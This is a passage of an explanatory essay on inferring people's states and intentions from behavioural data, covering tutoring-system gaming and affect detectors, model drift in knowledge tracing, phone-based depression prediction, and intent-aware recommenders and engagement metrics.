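To build a gaming detector, researchers first have trained coders watch pupils in class or read short stretches of the log, called clips, and mark whether the pupil is gaming. A clip might show three wrong answers in six seconds, or four requests for hints with no time to read them. The researchers then turn each clip into numbers, such as the pause before each answer and the share of hints the pupil opened, and train a model to reproduce the coders' labels. Some detectors use rules written by experts instead, and others combine the two approaches.

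A detector has to be tested on pupils who were not in its training data. In *Gaming the System*, a look back at eight years of this research, Baker warns that if clips from one pupil appear in both the training and the test data, the test only shows that the detector works on new actions by pupils it was trained on. Baker describes the group's detector as validated but gives no figure for its agreement with the coders. The coders can be wrong too, since a pupil who rushes to the last hint may want to study it as a worked example.

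Researchers have changed their view of gaming. Baker and co-authors first treated it as a kind of off-task behaviour, like chatting to a neighbour, and put that phrase in the title of their 2004 paper. Baker now regrets the title. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, by Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, reviews research which found that pupils who game are not especially likely to be off task, and that gaming goes with frustration more than with general disengagement. It is also more common when the material is abstract or ambiguous. So even when a detector correctly flags that a pupil is trying to avoid the exercise, her teacher may be wrong to conclude that she doesn't want to learn.

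Gaming also depends on who is watching. A colleague told Baker that students in her laboratory stopped gaming when she asked them to. In classrooms, Baker's team saw students stop when the teacher told them to and start again as soon as the teacher walked away.

### Boredom, confusion and concentration

Detectors of pupils' feelings usually learn from classroom observers too. For *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025) sent observers into middle-school classes using the maths program MATHia. The observers watched one pupil at a time and recorded what each seemed to be feeling. The researchers matched each observation to the program's log, concentrating on the 20 seconds before it, and calculated 157 features, such as the number of errors. They then trained a separate detector for each feeling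 and tested it on pupils it had not learned from.

The AUCs were 0.74 for frustration, 0.68 for boredom, 0.66 for concentration and 0.65 for confusion, which is typical of this kind of detector. They may be slightly too high, because the researchers tried five methods for each feeling and kept the one with the highest score.

The observers marked pupils as bored about 10% of the time. If the boredom detector's scores followed bell curves of equal width for bored and other pupils, a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of the pupils who weren't bored would catch about 43% of those who were, and about one flag in five would be correct.

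Researchers in this field often report kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose a coder and a detector each mark 70% of clips as "concentrating". By chance, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of clips. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

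The observers in the MATHia study had to reach a kappa above 0.6 with one another during training. Detectors do much worse. *Ensuring Reliability of Educational Data Mining Detectors for Diverse Populations of Learners* reports an average kappa of 0.27 for detectors of four feelings in ASSISTments when they were tested on new pupils from the same kind of community. On pupils from other kinds of community, kappa was close to 0. In the example above, a kappa of 0.27 would mean agreement on about 69% of clips. A detector that marked every clip as "concentrating" would agree with the coder on 70%, but it would have a kappa of 0 and never find a bored pupil.

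In *Sensor-Free Predictive Models of Affect in an Online Learning Environment*, Harrison, Wixon and colleagues had pupils report their own feelings instead of relying on observers. About every five minutes, a maths program called MathSpring prompted 85 eighth-graders to rate their interest, excitement, confidence or frustration from 1 to 5. The researchers built two models for each feeling, one to predict whether a pupil felt it at least a little and the other whether the pupil felt it at least somewhat.

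Only one of the eight models was significantly more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. It predicted whether a pupil was at least a little interested, with 67% accuracy and a kappa of 0.35. Three models were significantly worse than that baseline. Eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one false success. The study was small and used only four features of the log, so it can't show that pupils' own reports are harder to predict than observers' labels. But the two frustration models had AUCs of 0.53 and 0.39, far below the 0.74 that Nasiar and colleagues found for observers' labels of frustration.

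Harrison and colleagues had also expected pupils to change topic when they were frustrated, but pupils who changed topic more often reported more interest and less frustration, perhaps because many were moving on after finishing something.

### What online students meant to do

Most people who enrol in free online courses don't finish them, but many never planned to. Justin Reich's 2014 study of nine of Harvard's free online HarvardX courses compared what students said they intended at the start with whether they earned a certificate. On average, 22% of those who intended to complete the course earned one, compared with 6% of those who only intended to browse.

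Students who said they intended to finish were more than three times as likely to do so as other students. Stated intention was still a poor predictor of completion, and the gap between intention and action was much wider than in the exercise studies, where about half of those who intended to act did.

When a dropout predictor is trained on certificate records, a student who watches the two lectures she came for and leaves satisfied is labelled a dropout, just like one who planned to finish but fell behind in the third week. As with patients who miss appointments, correctly predicting that a student will drop out doesn't show whether she needs help.

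### Did acting on the inference help?

There is little evidence that these inferences improve learning, and the best of it concerns gaming. Vanacore and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Baker and others in which an animated dog looked pleased when pupils made an effort and frustrated when they gamed. The program also gave pupils extra work on the material they had skipped. These pupils gamed less than a control group and did better on a test afterwards, though the extra work may have contributed more than the dog.

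Efforts that only discourage gaming have achieved less. In another study, delaying hints by ten seconds and advising pupils to use them sparingly reduced hint use but didn't change overall performance. In two others, showing pupils graphs of their own behaviour reduced gaming, but the researchers didn't measure whether the pupils learned more.

Vanacore and colleagues used a detector to study which pupils benefit from which kind of program. They analysed a randomised trial in ten schools, where pupils spent nine half-hour sessions on algebra. Some did ordinary problems with immediate hints and feedback, some did the same problems with hints and feedback delayed until the end of each set, and the rest played one of two maths games. The researchers estimated how likely each pupil was to game the ordinary version, even if the pupil never used it, and compared the programs' effects on pupils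 who were more or less likely to do so.

Pupils with a low tendency to game the system learned more with immediate hints, while those with a high tendency may have learned more with delayed hints. One of the maths games helped pupils whatever their tendency, but the other had a negative effect on those inclined to game the system. A school that gave all such pupils a maths game to win back their interest could therefore have made things worse if it chose the second one. Estimating a change's effect on each kind of person in this way is close to the test that Ascarza recommends for retention offers.

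In knowledge tracing, the key decision is when to let a pupil move on. Meng and colleagues cite a randomised study of ALEKS, another tutoring program, in which a stricter rule modestly improved how much students remembered, though the effect varied between students and subjects. In Meng and colleagues' own analysis of past records, however, stricter pass marks could hold weaker pupils back and did not reliably narrow the gap in later performance between them and stronger pupils. In the most unequal case, pupils with the strongest earlier results moved on 3.26 times as often as those with the weakest.

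It is hard to tell from ordinary logs whether help works. In the MathSpring study, pupils who received more prompts and encouraging messages reported more frustration and less interest. The messages may have annoyed them, but the program also sent more messages to pupils who kept getting questions wrong, who already had reason to be frustrated.

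## Do the models keep working over time and on other people?

Researchers usually test a detector on data collected at about the same time and place as its training data, but a school or company that adopts it will run it on later data, and often on different people. Loss of accuracy over time is called drift, and a model's performance on people or places outside its training data is called transfer. Researchers test drift and transfer less often than ordinary accuracy, partly because each test needs a second dataset with its own ground truth.

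### A gaming detector sixteen years later

Replacing a detector of gaming the system is expensive because trained coders must label new clips, so a school may keep using an old one for years. By contrast, a tutoring program can refit Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) from its ordinary logs.

To find out how well that works, Levin, Baker and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on 18,737 labelled clips from 2005 and tested them on 594 clips from 2021 (*Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*). Both sets came from the same maths program, which had changed its name from Cognitive Tutor to MATHia. Coders had marked about 5% of the clips in each set as gaming. The table gives the AUCs.

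| Algorithm | Trained and tested on 2005 data | Trained and tested on 2021 data | Trained on 2005 data, tested on 2021 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.33 |

The single decision tree, which sorts clips by a series of yes-or-no questions, performed almost as well after 16 years. The random forest fell to the level of guessing, and the boosted trees did even worse. Given one clip with gaming and one without, the boosted trees scored the wrong clip higher two times in three.

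The 2021 test set contained only 31 clips with gaming, so these figures are rough. A standard formula gives 95% intervals of about 0.61 to 0.82 for the decision tree and 0.25 to 0.42 for the boosted trees. The boosted trees' failure is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the decision tree may have lost more accuracy than the table shows.

An AUC well below 0.5 means that the old clues were still informative, but tended to indicate the opposite of what the model had learned. Levin and colleagues suspect that the meaning of the program's labels had changed. MATHia separates common mistakes, for which it has a prepared response, from other errors, which are more likely to be guesses. Its designers added to the list of common mistakes over the years, so a wrong answer that counted as an unusual error in 2005 might count as a common mistake in 2021. They also introduced a delay between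 hints and stopped treating every request for a hint as a wrong answer.

The boosted trees trained on the 2005 data relied mainly on these labels. The single tree used a wider mix of clues, including whether the pupil was trying a step for the first time. This explanation is plausible, but the pupils and the course content had changed too, and the study can't separate their effects.

Levin and colleagues describe the result as a contrast between classic and contemporary algorithms. The algorithms' flexibility may matter more than their age, since random forests and neural networks were already available when researchers built the original detector. A flexible algorithm can combine many small patterns in its training data, and some of those patterns are specific to one version of the program or one group of schools. Testing on new pupils from the same year doesn't reveal this problem, because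 those pupils use the same version.

### Knowledge tracing from year to year

Models of what pupils know also lose accuracy, though more slowly. In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) used ASSISTments records from the five school years from 2019–20 to 2023–24. They drew ten samples of 50,000 assignments from each year, trained models on each sample, and tested them on data from the same year and every later one.

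The researchers compared four kinds of model, one of them in two versions. The table shows each model's AUC in the training year and its average drop per year after that, both estimated by fitting a straight line to the model's results.

| Model | AUC in training year | Loss per year | Adjustable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BKT, allowing for forgetting | 0.84 | 0.010 | 2,012 |
| Logistic regression on past right and wrong answers | 0.73 | 0.015 | 1,208 |
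| Recurrent neural network | 0.74 | 0.020 | 734,026 |
| Attention network, using skills | 0.88 | 0.028 | 262,982 |
| Attention network, using individual exercises | 0.92 | 0.049 | 12,400,658 |

An attention network can give weight to any earlier answer in a pupil's record when it predicts the next one. The two attention networks were the most accurate at first and declined fastest. BKT would overtake both after about two years, according to the fitted lines. A platform that retrains its model every summer could reasonably choose an attention network, while one that expects to go five years without retraining would probably do better with BKT.

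The declines were not as steady as the straight lines suggest. The network that used individual exercises declined most in its first year, while BKT's decline seemed to level off after three or four years. The size of BKT's decline is unclear, because the paper puts it at about 0.03 over four years in one passage and at 0.05 or more in another.

The number of parameters does not fully explain which models declined fastest. The recurrent network had nearly three times as many as the skill-based attention network but lost accuracy more slowly. Lee and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism is responsible, because it can pick up patterns that stretch over months, such as the order in which classes cover topics, which schools change. They did not test this explanation. The exercise-based network may also have lost accuracy because it learns about particular exercises, and teachers assign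 different ones from year to year.

The pandemic complicates the comparison. Only models trained on 2019–20 data could be tested after a four-year gap, and schools closed partway through that first year. After filtering, the records covered 228,207 students in 2019–20, 437,500 the next year and 50,896 in 2023–24, so the mix of students probably changed a lot. BKT's starting AUC of 0.84 is much higher than the 0.67 that Saputra found on other ASSISTments data. How researchers prepare the records evidently matters, so it is safer to compare each model with its own earlier score than to rank the models against one another.

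An earlier study, *Knowledge Tracing Over Time* (Lee, Croteau and colleagues, 2023), found that performance was relatively stable across four school years and suggested that ageing was a much smaller problem for knowledge tracing than for gaming detectors. However, it tested only BKT, with and without forgetting. The later study found BKT to be the most stable model, so the two results are compatible.

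The 2023 study also shows that a model's ageing can be measured against its own earlier score or against a newly trained model. A basic BKT model trained on pre-pandemic data had an AUC of 0.732 on other data from that period and 0.727 on later data, so its score hardly fell. But a model trained on data from the later period scored 0.749 on that period. The later answers seem to have been easier to predict, which hid part of the old model's weakness. A school deciding whether to retrain needs to know how much better a new model would do, which it can't tell from the old model's score alone.

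### Has the model drifted, or have people changed their minds?

Lee and Heffernan (2025), in *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing*, set out three standard types of change that can cause a model to start making more mistakes. Here, X stands for the behaviour that the model uses and Y for what it predicts.

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. People behave differently, but each behaviour still means what it did.
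- In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) stays the same. The state becomes more or less common, but people in that state behave as before.
- In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes but P(X) stays the same. The same behaviour now means something else.

Real changes often mix these types. In the shop example, buyers open the shipping page with probability 0.40 and browsers open it with probability 0.05. Suppose the shop redesigns its site to print the delivery charge next to each lamp. The model then drifts even though nobody's intentions have changed, because buyers have less reason to open the shipping page and their probability of doing so falls to 0.10. If a visitor opens it on her first page view, the probability that she is buying is now 0.29, but the old model still gives 0.62.

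A hidden Markov model allows for shoppers changing their intentions during a visit, so such a change doesn't mean the model has drifted. If a shopper decides against the lamp halfway through her visit, the estimated probability that she intends to buy will fall as she goes back to browsing, provided the model is working properly. If a recession means that fewer visitors arrive planning to buy, the model's initial probability will be too high, but each click may still indicate the same intention as before. The shop could then correct a few probabilities and keep the rest of the model.

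If fewer of the flagged visitors buy, the flag may have become a worse sign of intention, or people with the same intention may have found the lamp out of stock. The shop can't always tell which from sales figures, so it would have to ask some visitors what they planned. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their five-year test, which shows that the models lost accuracy but not what changed in the pupils' answers.

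A correct inference about someone's intention can also go out of date, even if the model never drifts. In the exercise studies that Conner and Norman reviewed, intentions predicted behaviour much less well among people whose intentions had changed since the researchers asked about them. A shop that stores "intends to buy a lamp" in a customer's profile has the same problem a month later. Retraining the model wouldn't correct the profile; the shop would have to infer the customer's intention again.

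### Depression and movement in a wider population

Applying a model to different people can cause more problems than using it a few years later. Much of the early evidence that phones can detect depression came from small groups of students, who share a campus and a timetable. In *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the same procedure to 57 students at one university and to 5,262 people across the United States. All of them used the MindDoc app, which asked about their symptoms over two weeks while recording their location.

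The researchers calculated 170 measures of movement for each person and used them to separate people with at least mild depression from the rest. The AUC was 0.82 among the students and 0.57 in the national sample. In that sample, demographic details alone did slightly better, at 0.59, and combining location data, demographic details and step counts gave only 0.60.

Müller and colleagues trained a separate model on each sample, so they did not test whether the students' model would work on everyone else. Their result is in some ways more discouraging, because even a model trained on the national sample learned very little from it.

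The students' score is uncertain because there were only 57 of them. The researchers give a margin of 0.03 either way, but it comes from repeatedly dividing the same people into training and test sets. If half of them were depressed, an ordinary 95% interval would run from about 0.71 to 0.93. Adding step counts and demographic details lowered the score to 0.72, which suggests that models fitted to so few people are fragile. Still, the difference between the samples is too large for chance to explain easily.

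Age is unlikely to be the main reason, since 60% of the national sample were between 18 and 25. Müller and colleagues point out that students at one university follow similar rules and routines, so a student who stays in her room is departing from what the others do. Someone in the wider population may be at home because she works there, has young children or has the flu. Timing may also matter, because the students took part in spring 2020, as the pandemic began, while the national data ended that February.

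Training separate models for more similar groups did not help, which suggests that mixing different kinds of people was not the whole problem. The researchers grouped people by one or two characteristics, such as age, gender, education or type of area. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and averaged 0.52. Grouping people by how they moved did not help either. Some of the groups were small, but the larger ones did no better.

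### When the same behaviour has opposite meanings

Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, investigated why such models do badly in large, mixed populations. They used phone data on location, screen use and sleep from 650 people across the United States, and depression questionnaires that each person answered over 16 weeks. The best model had an AUC of 0.55 on people it had not learned from, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), which funded the research, generously describes the model as "only moderately accurate" in its public summary, *Smartphone Data May Not Reliably Predict Depression Risk in Diverse Groups*.

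The model generally predicted lower risk for people who moved more, in line with earlier research. The researchers then estimated the link separately for different groups. One measure, location entropy, is higher when people divide their time more evenly between places. Each increase of one standard deviation in location entropy was associated with odds of depression about 0.71 times as high among people with family incomes of $60,000 to $99,999, but about 1.42 times as high among those with family incomes below $20,000.

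The researchers suggest that people on low incomes may travel for stressful reasons, such as dealing with benefits offices. Much of the study took place during the pandemic, when leaving home could also mean doing a job with a high risk of infection. More phone use in the morning went with less depression among people aged 18 to 25 but more depression among those aged 65 to 74.

With so many groups and measures, some reversals would appear by chance, and the oldest group had only 22 people. The finding about movement is more convincing because it recurs in several related measures and among people who had no health insurance or were on disability. It still comes from one study, and the phone data do not show why anyone was travelling.

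These reversals affect who gets flagged. Among people with family incomes below $20,000, the AUC was 0.46, so the model could not separate those with depression from those without. It also tended to give this group higher scores. A healthy person in the group scored lower than a depressed person outside it only 42% of the time. A clinic that contacted the people with the highest scores would tend to call healthy people on low incomes and miss depressed people with higher incomes.

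### Four years of students

The largest tests of transfer in this field come from the GLOBEM project. In *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) mainly examined whether a depression detector trained on students from some years would work on students from another. They collected phone and Fitbit data from 497 students at one American university for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. Some students took part in more than one year, which gave 705 person-years of data. The students also answered regular questions about their symptoms.

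The researchers tested 18 algorithms. Nine came from earlier studies of depression, and the others were general methods for handling new kinds of data, including Reorder, which the researchers developed themselves. While learning to detect depression, Reorder also learns to put shuffled days back in order, which is meant to help it learn lasting features of people's routines. The table gives the balanced accuracy of three of the best performers. Always guessing the more common answer would score 0.50.

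| Algorithm | Same students, later in the same spring | A year left out of training | Across the start of the pandemic | Same students, in other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about daily routines | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Trends in each sensor, combined | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Reorder | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

The algorithm with the highest score in the first column did no better than guessing on data from a new year. Reorder scored highest on a new year, at 0.55. About 47% of the weekly answers indicated at least mild symptoms. If Reorder were equally good at recognising students with and without such symptoms, a flag would raise the probability that a student had them from 47% to only about 52%.

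The results in the first column may also be inflated, because the training data included earlier weeks from the same students. An algorithm could score well by recognising a student and repeating her usual answer. With 50 days of behavioural data from each participant, a simple random forest could correctly identify which of 705 person-years a day came from for 46% of the remaining days.

Reversed meanings only partly explain these results. Some links between behaviour and depression had the same direction in all four years. Students who slept less, or unlocked their phones more often at night, tended to report more symptoms. But even the strongest of these correlations were only slightly above 0.1, so a model that relied on them would transfer between years but be inaccurate in all of them.

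In a companion study, *GLOBEM*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of time from the effect of changing people, using data from 534 students at two universities in 2018 and 2019. The best AUC was 0.53 when they trained on one university and tested on the other, and 0.54 when they trained on one year and tested on the other. It rose to 0.62 when they limited the test across years to students who had taken part in both. They conclude that differences between people are a bigger obstacle than changes in the same person. But only 81 students took part in both years, and recognising a student who is usually depressed could again account for some of the improvement.

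*TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a large language model describe a person's recent behaviour in ordinary language, then predict symptoms from that description alone. The idea is that "her routine has become irregular" may mean the same thing at two universities even if the underlying numbers differ. The training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate predictions, so nobody has to write examples for the model to copy.

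On datasets left out of training, this system reduced the average error in predicting depression scores by 3.2% to 9.6% compared with strong methods that did not use language models. The gains for anxiety were similar. It also worked without further training on a second collection of data from different sensors. This is progress on a problem where many methods had failed, but the gains are small in absolute terms. If an older method were wrong by 1.50 points on average, the new one would be wrong by between 1.36 and 1.45. A lower average error doesn't show whether the system can tell when a particular person is getting worse.

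### Why did one classroom detector transfer and another fail?

Two studies of models that detect students' feelings seem to conflict. In 2014, Ocumpaugh and colleagues found that models trained on urban, suburban or rural pupils using ASSISTments, an online maths platform, did not work on the other two groups. In 2019, Jensen and colleagues used data from 69,174 students on another online maths platform and found that a model trained on one group of students worked almost as well on others.

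The amount of data is probably part of the explanation. Classroom observers can watch only a limited number of pupils, so a detector trained on rural pupils may have learned the habits of a few rural classrooms. A group drawn from tens of thousands of students will include many teachers and schools, so a model trained on it is less likely to treat one classroom's habits as signs of boredom.

The two studies also differ in what they tested. Jensen and colleagues grouped students by how they used the platform and by demographic characteristics, and these groups may behave more alike than pupils from a city school and a village school. Their labels came from students' reports of their own feelings, while the ASSISTments detectors learned from observers' labels. If observers interpret quiet pupils differently in different schools, a detector could fail because the labels changed. A small drop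 in score is also less impressive if a detector was weak to begin with, because a score near chance can't fall far.

One way to find out would be to retrain the large study's models on a few classrooms at a time. If they then failed on other groups, the amount and variety of the original data would probably explain the difference. But success across groups on one platform in one year would not show that a detector could keep working after a redesign like MATHia's.

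### Would a model for each person solve the problem?

Personal models, like the mood models built for individual patients, are the obvious way to handle these differences between people. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that a new user could answer questions for the first few weeks while a general model adjusts to her.

Personal mood models have helped some patients, but the gains were often small when researchers tested the models on later days and compared them with simple baselines. Personalising the model built by Adler and colleagues raised its AUC from 0.55 to 0.68. But assuming that each person's first questionnaire result would never change gave an AUC above 0.80 without using any phone data.

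As with the pooled scores in Balliu and colleagues' study, a rule can score well here by distinguishing between people, even if it can't detect when someone is getting worse. A fairer test of a personal model would compare each person's worse weeks with their own better weeks. A model that passed would provide information that a single questionnaire can't.

Personal models also need ground truth from the person herself, and somebody has to keep collecting it. If she changes jobs or has a baby, an evening at home may mean something different, and her model will drift just as a general one would. A personal model also can't be built for someone with no history to learn from. An online shop that sees five clicks from a new visitor has to interpret them based on what other people meant by similar clicks.

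## Do clicks and viewing time show what people want?

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products to show each person, usually by predicting what that person will click, watch or buy. Every visit produces new data, so the operator can keep retraining the model, and drift does less damage than it did to the 2005 gaming detectors. Establishing the ground truth about what people want is a harder problem than drift. If a system counts every finished video as a success, it can become very good at predicting what people will finish without anyone learning whether they were glad they watched it.

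### Inferring what brought someone to the site

Someone who opens a video app may want to continue a series, find something new or put on background music. *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Zanker, 2024) reviewed 85 papers on systems that try to account for such purposes. It found that researchers use the word "intent" loosely, sometimes for little more than a recent interest in a topic. The user's true intent is usually unknown, so most researchers test how well their systems predict recorded choices.

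A model from Google has also had a live test. Chang, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Latent User Intent Modeling for Sequential Recommenders*, added it to a recommendation platform with billions of users. It has no list of possible intents. It represents intent as a vector, z, that links a person's recent behaviour to what the person does next. Training involves three neural networks:

- The prior network estimates z from the past, including clicks and searches in the last 15 minutes, the time of day and the type of device.
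- The encoder estimates z with hindsight, from the same information plus behaviour in the next 15 minutes.
- The decoder tries to reconstruct the next 15 minutes from z alone.

The networks adjust their parameters to maximise

(how well z reconstructs later behaviour) − (how far the hindsight estimate of z differs from the prior estimate)

The first term makes z carry information about what the person will do. The second trains the prior network to approximate the estimate that the encoder makes with hindsight. Only the prior network runs in live use, so the system doesn't use future information. The system draws a value of z, adds it to a summary of the person's history, and uses the result to pick several hundred candidates from millions of items. A separate system then ranks these and other candidates.

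Chang and colleagues checked what z had captured by measuring how far the hindsight estimate moved from the prior one. It moved further when people watched something new, tried a new topic, or started or stopped searching. So z responds to changes in behaviour, but so would any good summary of future behaviour, whether or not it matched a purpose the viewer would recognise.

In the three-week live test, the version with the intent model raised a measure of users' overall enjoyment by 0.07% (95% interval 0.02% to 0.11%) and the number of different topics they engaged with by 0.10% (0.08% to 0.13%). The researchers do not explain how they measured enjoyment. If a billion people each watched for an hour a day, and the gain took the form of extra enjoyable viewing, 0.07% would be about 2.5 seconds per person a day, or 700,000 hours a day in total.

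No viewer would notice such a gain, but a company can reasonably want it because it can apply the same software to everyone. The interval is narrow mainly because so many people were in the test. The gain grew over the three weeks, so a longer test might have found a larger one. Still, the comparison shows only that adding the three networks helped. An extra summary of the last 15 minutes might be useful even if it had nothing to do with intent.

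Netflix's *IntentRec* (Oh and Feng, 2024) defines intents more concretely, giving each viewing choice four labels: the type of action (such as continuing a series or discovering something new), the genre, whether the title is a film or a show, and how recently it came out. The model predicts these labels and then uses them to predict the next title. On past records, it was 7.4% more accurate, in relative terms, than the strongest published rival. A little over half of its improvement on a simpler version came with this two-step design, and the rest from adding features of the past week's viewing.

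All four labels describe what the member did. Oh and Feng themselves mention a member who wants to watch a film but gets drawn into a new TV show. Her choice would be labelled as a show, although she wanted a film.

### Does the inferred intent add anything?

Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, tested whether intent-aware models beat older methods. They found 13 recent models from leading conferences and journals, and could get the code for five to run. They compared each of the five with six simpler methods, which they tuned carefully on the same data. One of the simpler methods, ItemKNN, recommends items similar to those a person has already used, and counts two items as similar if many of the same people used both.

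All five original papers included data from Amazon. The table shows the share of each person's held-back items that appeared in the model's top 20 recommendations, or top 10 for IDS4NR.

| Intent-aware model | Amazon data | Intent-aware model's score | Best simple method's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGCF | Books | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| KGIN | Books | 14.3% | 16.6% |
| IDS4NR | Music | 11.2% | 21.9% |
| DCCF | Books | 9.2% | 15.2% |
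| BIGCF | Books | 9.9% | 15.2% |

The rows use different versions of the data, so they can't be used to decide which intent-aware model is best. The gaps were smaller on some other datasets, but each model was less accurate than at least one simple method on every correctly prepared dataset. KGIN's published score of 16.8% would have been the highest in its row by a small margin, but Shehzad and colleagues could not reproduce it. They also found that information had leaked between the training and test data for 17,290 of 23,566 users in another of KGIN's datasets.

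The published comparisons had favoured the new models partly because their designers did not tune important settings of the rival methods. The new models were also slow to train. KGIN took about 33 hours on a dataset of fashion purchases, while ItemKNN took less than three minutes and was more accurate.

These results don't cover models that use the order of a person's actions, such as those from Google and Netflix. One of the five models recommended a wider range of films than the simple methods did, which some users may value. But the study shows that a model with a component called "intent" can rank first in a published comparison without making recommendations more accurate.

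Zerhoudi and Granitzer's *Beyond the Click* (2026) included a control for this problem. The researchers had large language models label each action in about 50,000 sessions with one of six states, such as following a promising lead, finding poor results or giving up. One model proposed labels, another challenged them and a third step settled disagreements. The researchers call the results "cognitive traces". The labels matched those of human experts 92.4% of the time on 500 sessions, but the researchers had adjusted the system using those same sessions, so this figure is probably too high.

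They then compared three versions of a prediction model. One used only behaviour, one added the inferred states, and one added the same states but shuffled their order within each session. The table gives F1 scores for film ratings from MovieLens and for web searches from AOL. A "positive" next action was a high film rating or a click on a search result.

| Prediction | Data | Behaviour only | With inferred states | With shuffled states |
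|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session will continue | Films | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.695 |
| Session will continue | Searches | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| Next action will be positive | Films | 0.667 | 0.709 | 0.703 |
| Next action will be positive | Searches | 0.955 | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| Person will explore something new | Films | 0.667 | 0.679 | 0.667 |
| Person will explore something new | Searches | 0.719 | 0.738 | 0.741 |

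The states helped with film ratings but hardly at all with searches, where clicks and new queries were already very informative. Even for films, shuffled states worked nearly as well on two of these three tasks. Zerhoudi and Granitzer conclude that much of the gain came from giving the network an extra input, whatever it contained.

That may underrate the labels, because shuffling them within a session does not change how many of each there are, so a session full of successes still looks successful. A more serious concern is that the language models were given the whole session before labelling any of it. One reason for the "giving up" label is that the session ended, so a model that predicts whether a session will continue may receive information about what happens later. The audit that Alzghoul and colleagues used on shopping data would have removed labels like these.

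### Comparing engagement with what users say

Some platforms now ask users directly. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey, shown at random between short videos, in which viewers rate how well the last video matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules for inferring interests from behaviour classified a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. The rules classified 59.5% of videos correctly overall. This is slightly worse than classifying every video as a non-match, which would have been correct about 61% of the time, since the published figures imply that about 39% of surveyed videos were matches.

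Meta then trained a model on the survey answers. Its predictions were 71.5% accurate overall, and 63.2% of its positive predictions were correct. Its inputs included the main system's predictions of what each viewer would do, such as liking or sharing a video. Behaviour therefore contained a good deal of information about what viewers would say, but the system needed their answers to learn how to use it. In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% without reducing engagement, which rose by 5.2%.

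Independent researchers have found a sharper conflict over politics. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

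Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, but among political tweets they slightly preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. If ratings followed bell curves, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time overall, but only about 45% of the time among political ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but nobody could have inferred from that result that users liked its political choices less.

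The content differed more than the ratings did. Tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Readers felt angrier after reading them (0.27), but also slightly happier (0.12). A single measure of engagement would combine these reactions.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the same platform after it was renamed X. In autumn 2024, they asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to identify which of these values the posts in the users' feeds expressed. They then compared each person's ranking of the values with those common in posts from accounts the person followed, and with those the algorithm tended to promote.

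People chose to follow accounts that roughly shared their values (average correlation 0.30), but the algorithm favoured posts that expressed values they ranked lower (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04).

How well engagement matched people's values also depended on the type of engagement. The posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was close to zero (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans). Replies were only 6.8% of the engagement, so Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a news summary of the study, overstates the findings when it reports that users engage more with content they disagree with.

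Replies may have had a large influence on Twitter's feed, because code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts that annoy them and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. This is plausible, but they did not test it causally, and their engagement data contained only 961 events from 149 people. About 65 of those events would be replies.

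Nikita Bier, a former head of product at X, supports part of this explanation in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier confirms that predicted replies had been the biggest reason posts designed to provoke anger appeared in people's feeds, and says X greatly reduced the problem by giving predicted replies more weight on friends' posts. A reply to a friend probably indicates interest more often than a reply to a hostile politician.

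### A user with two selves

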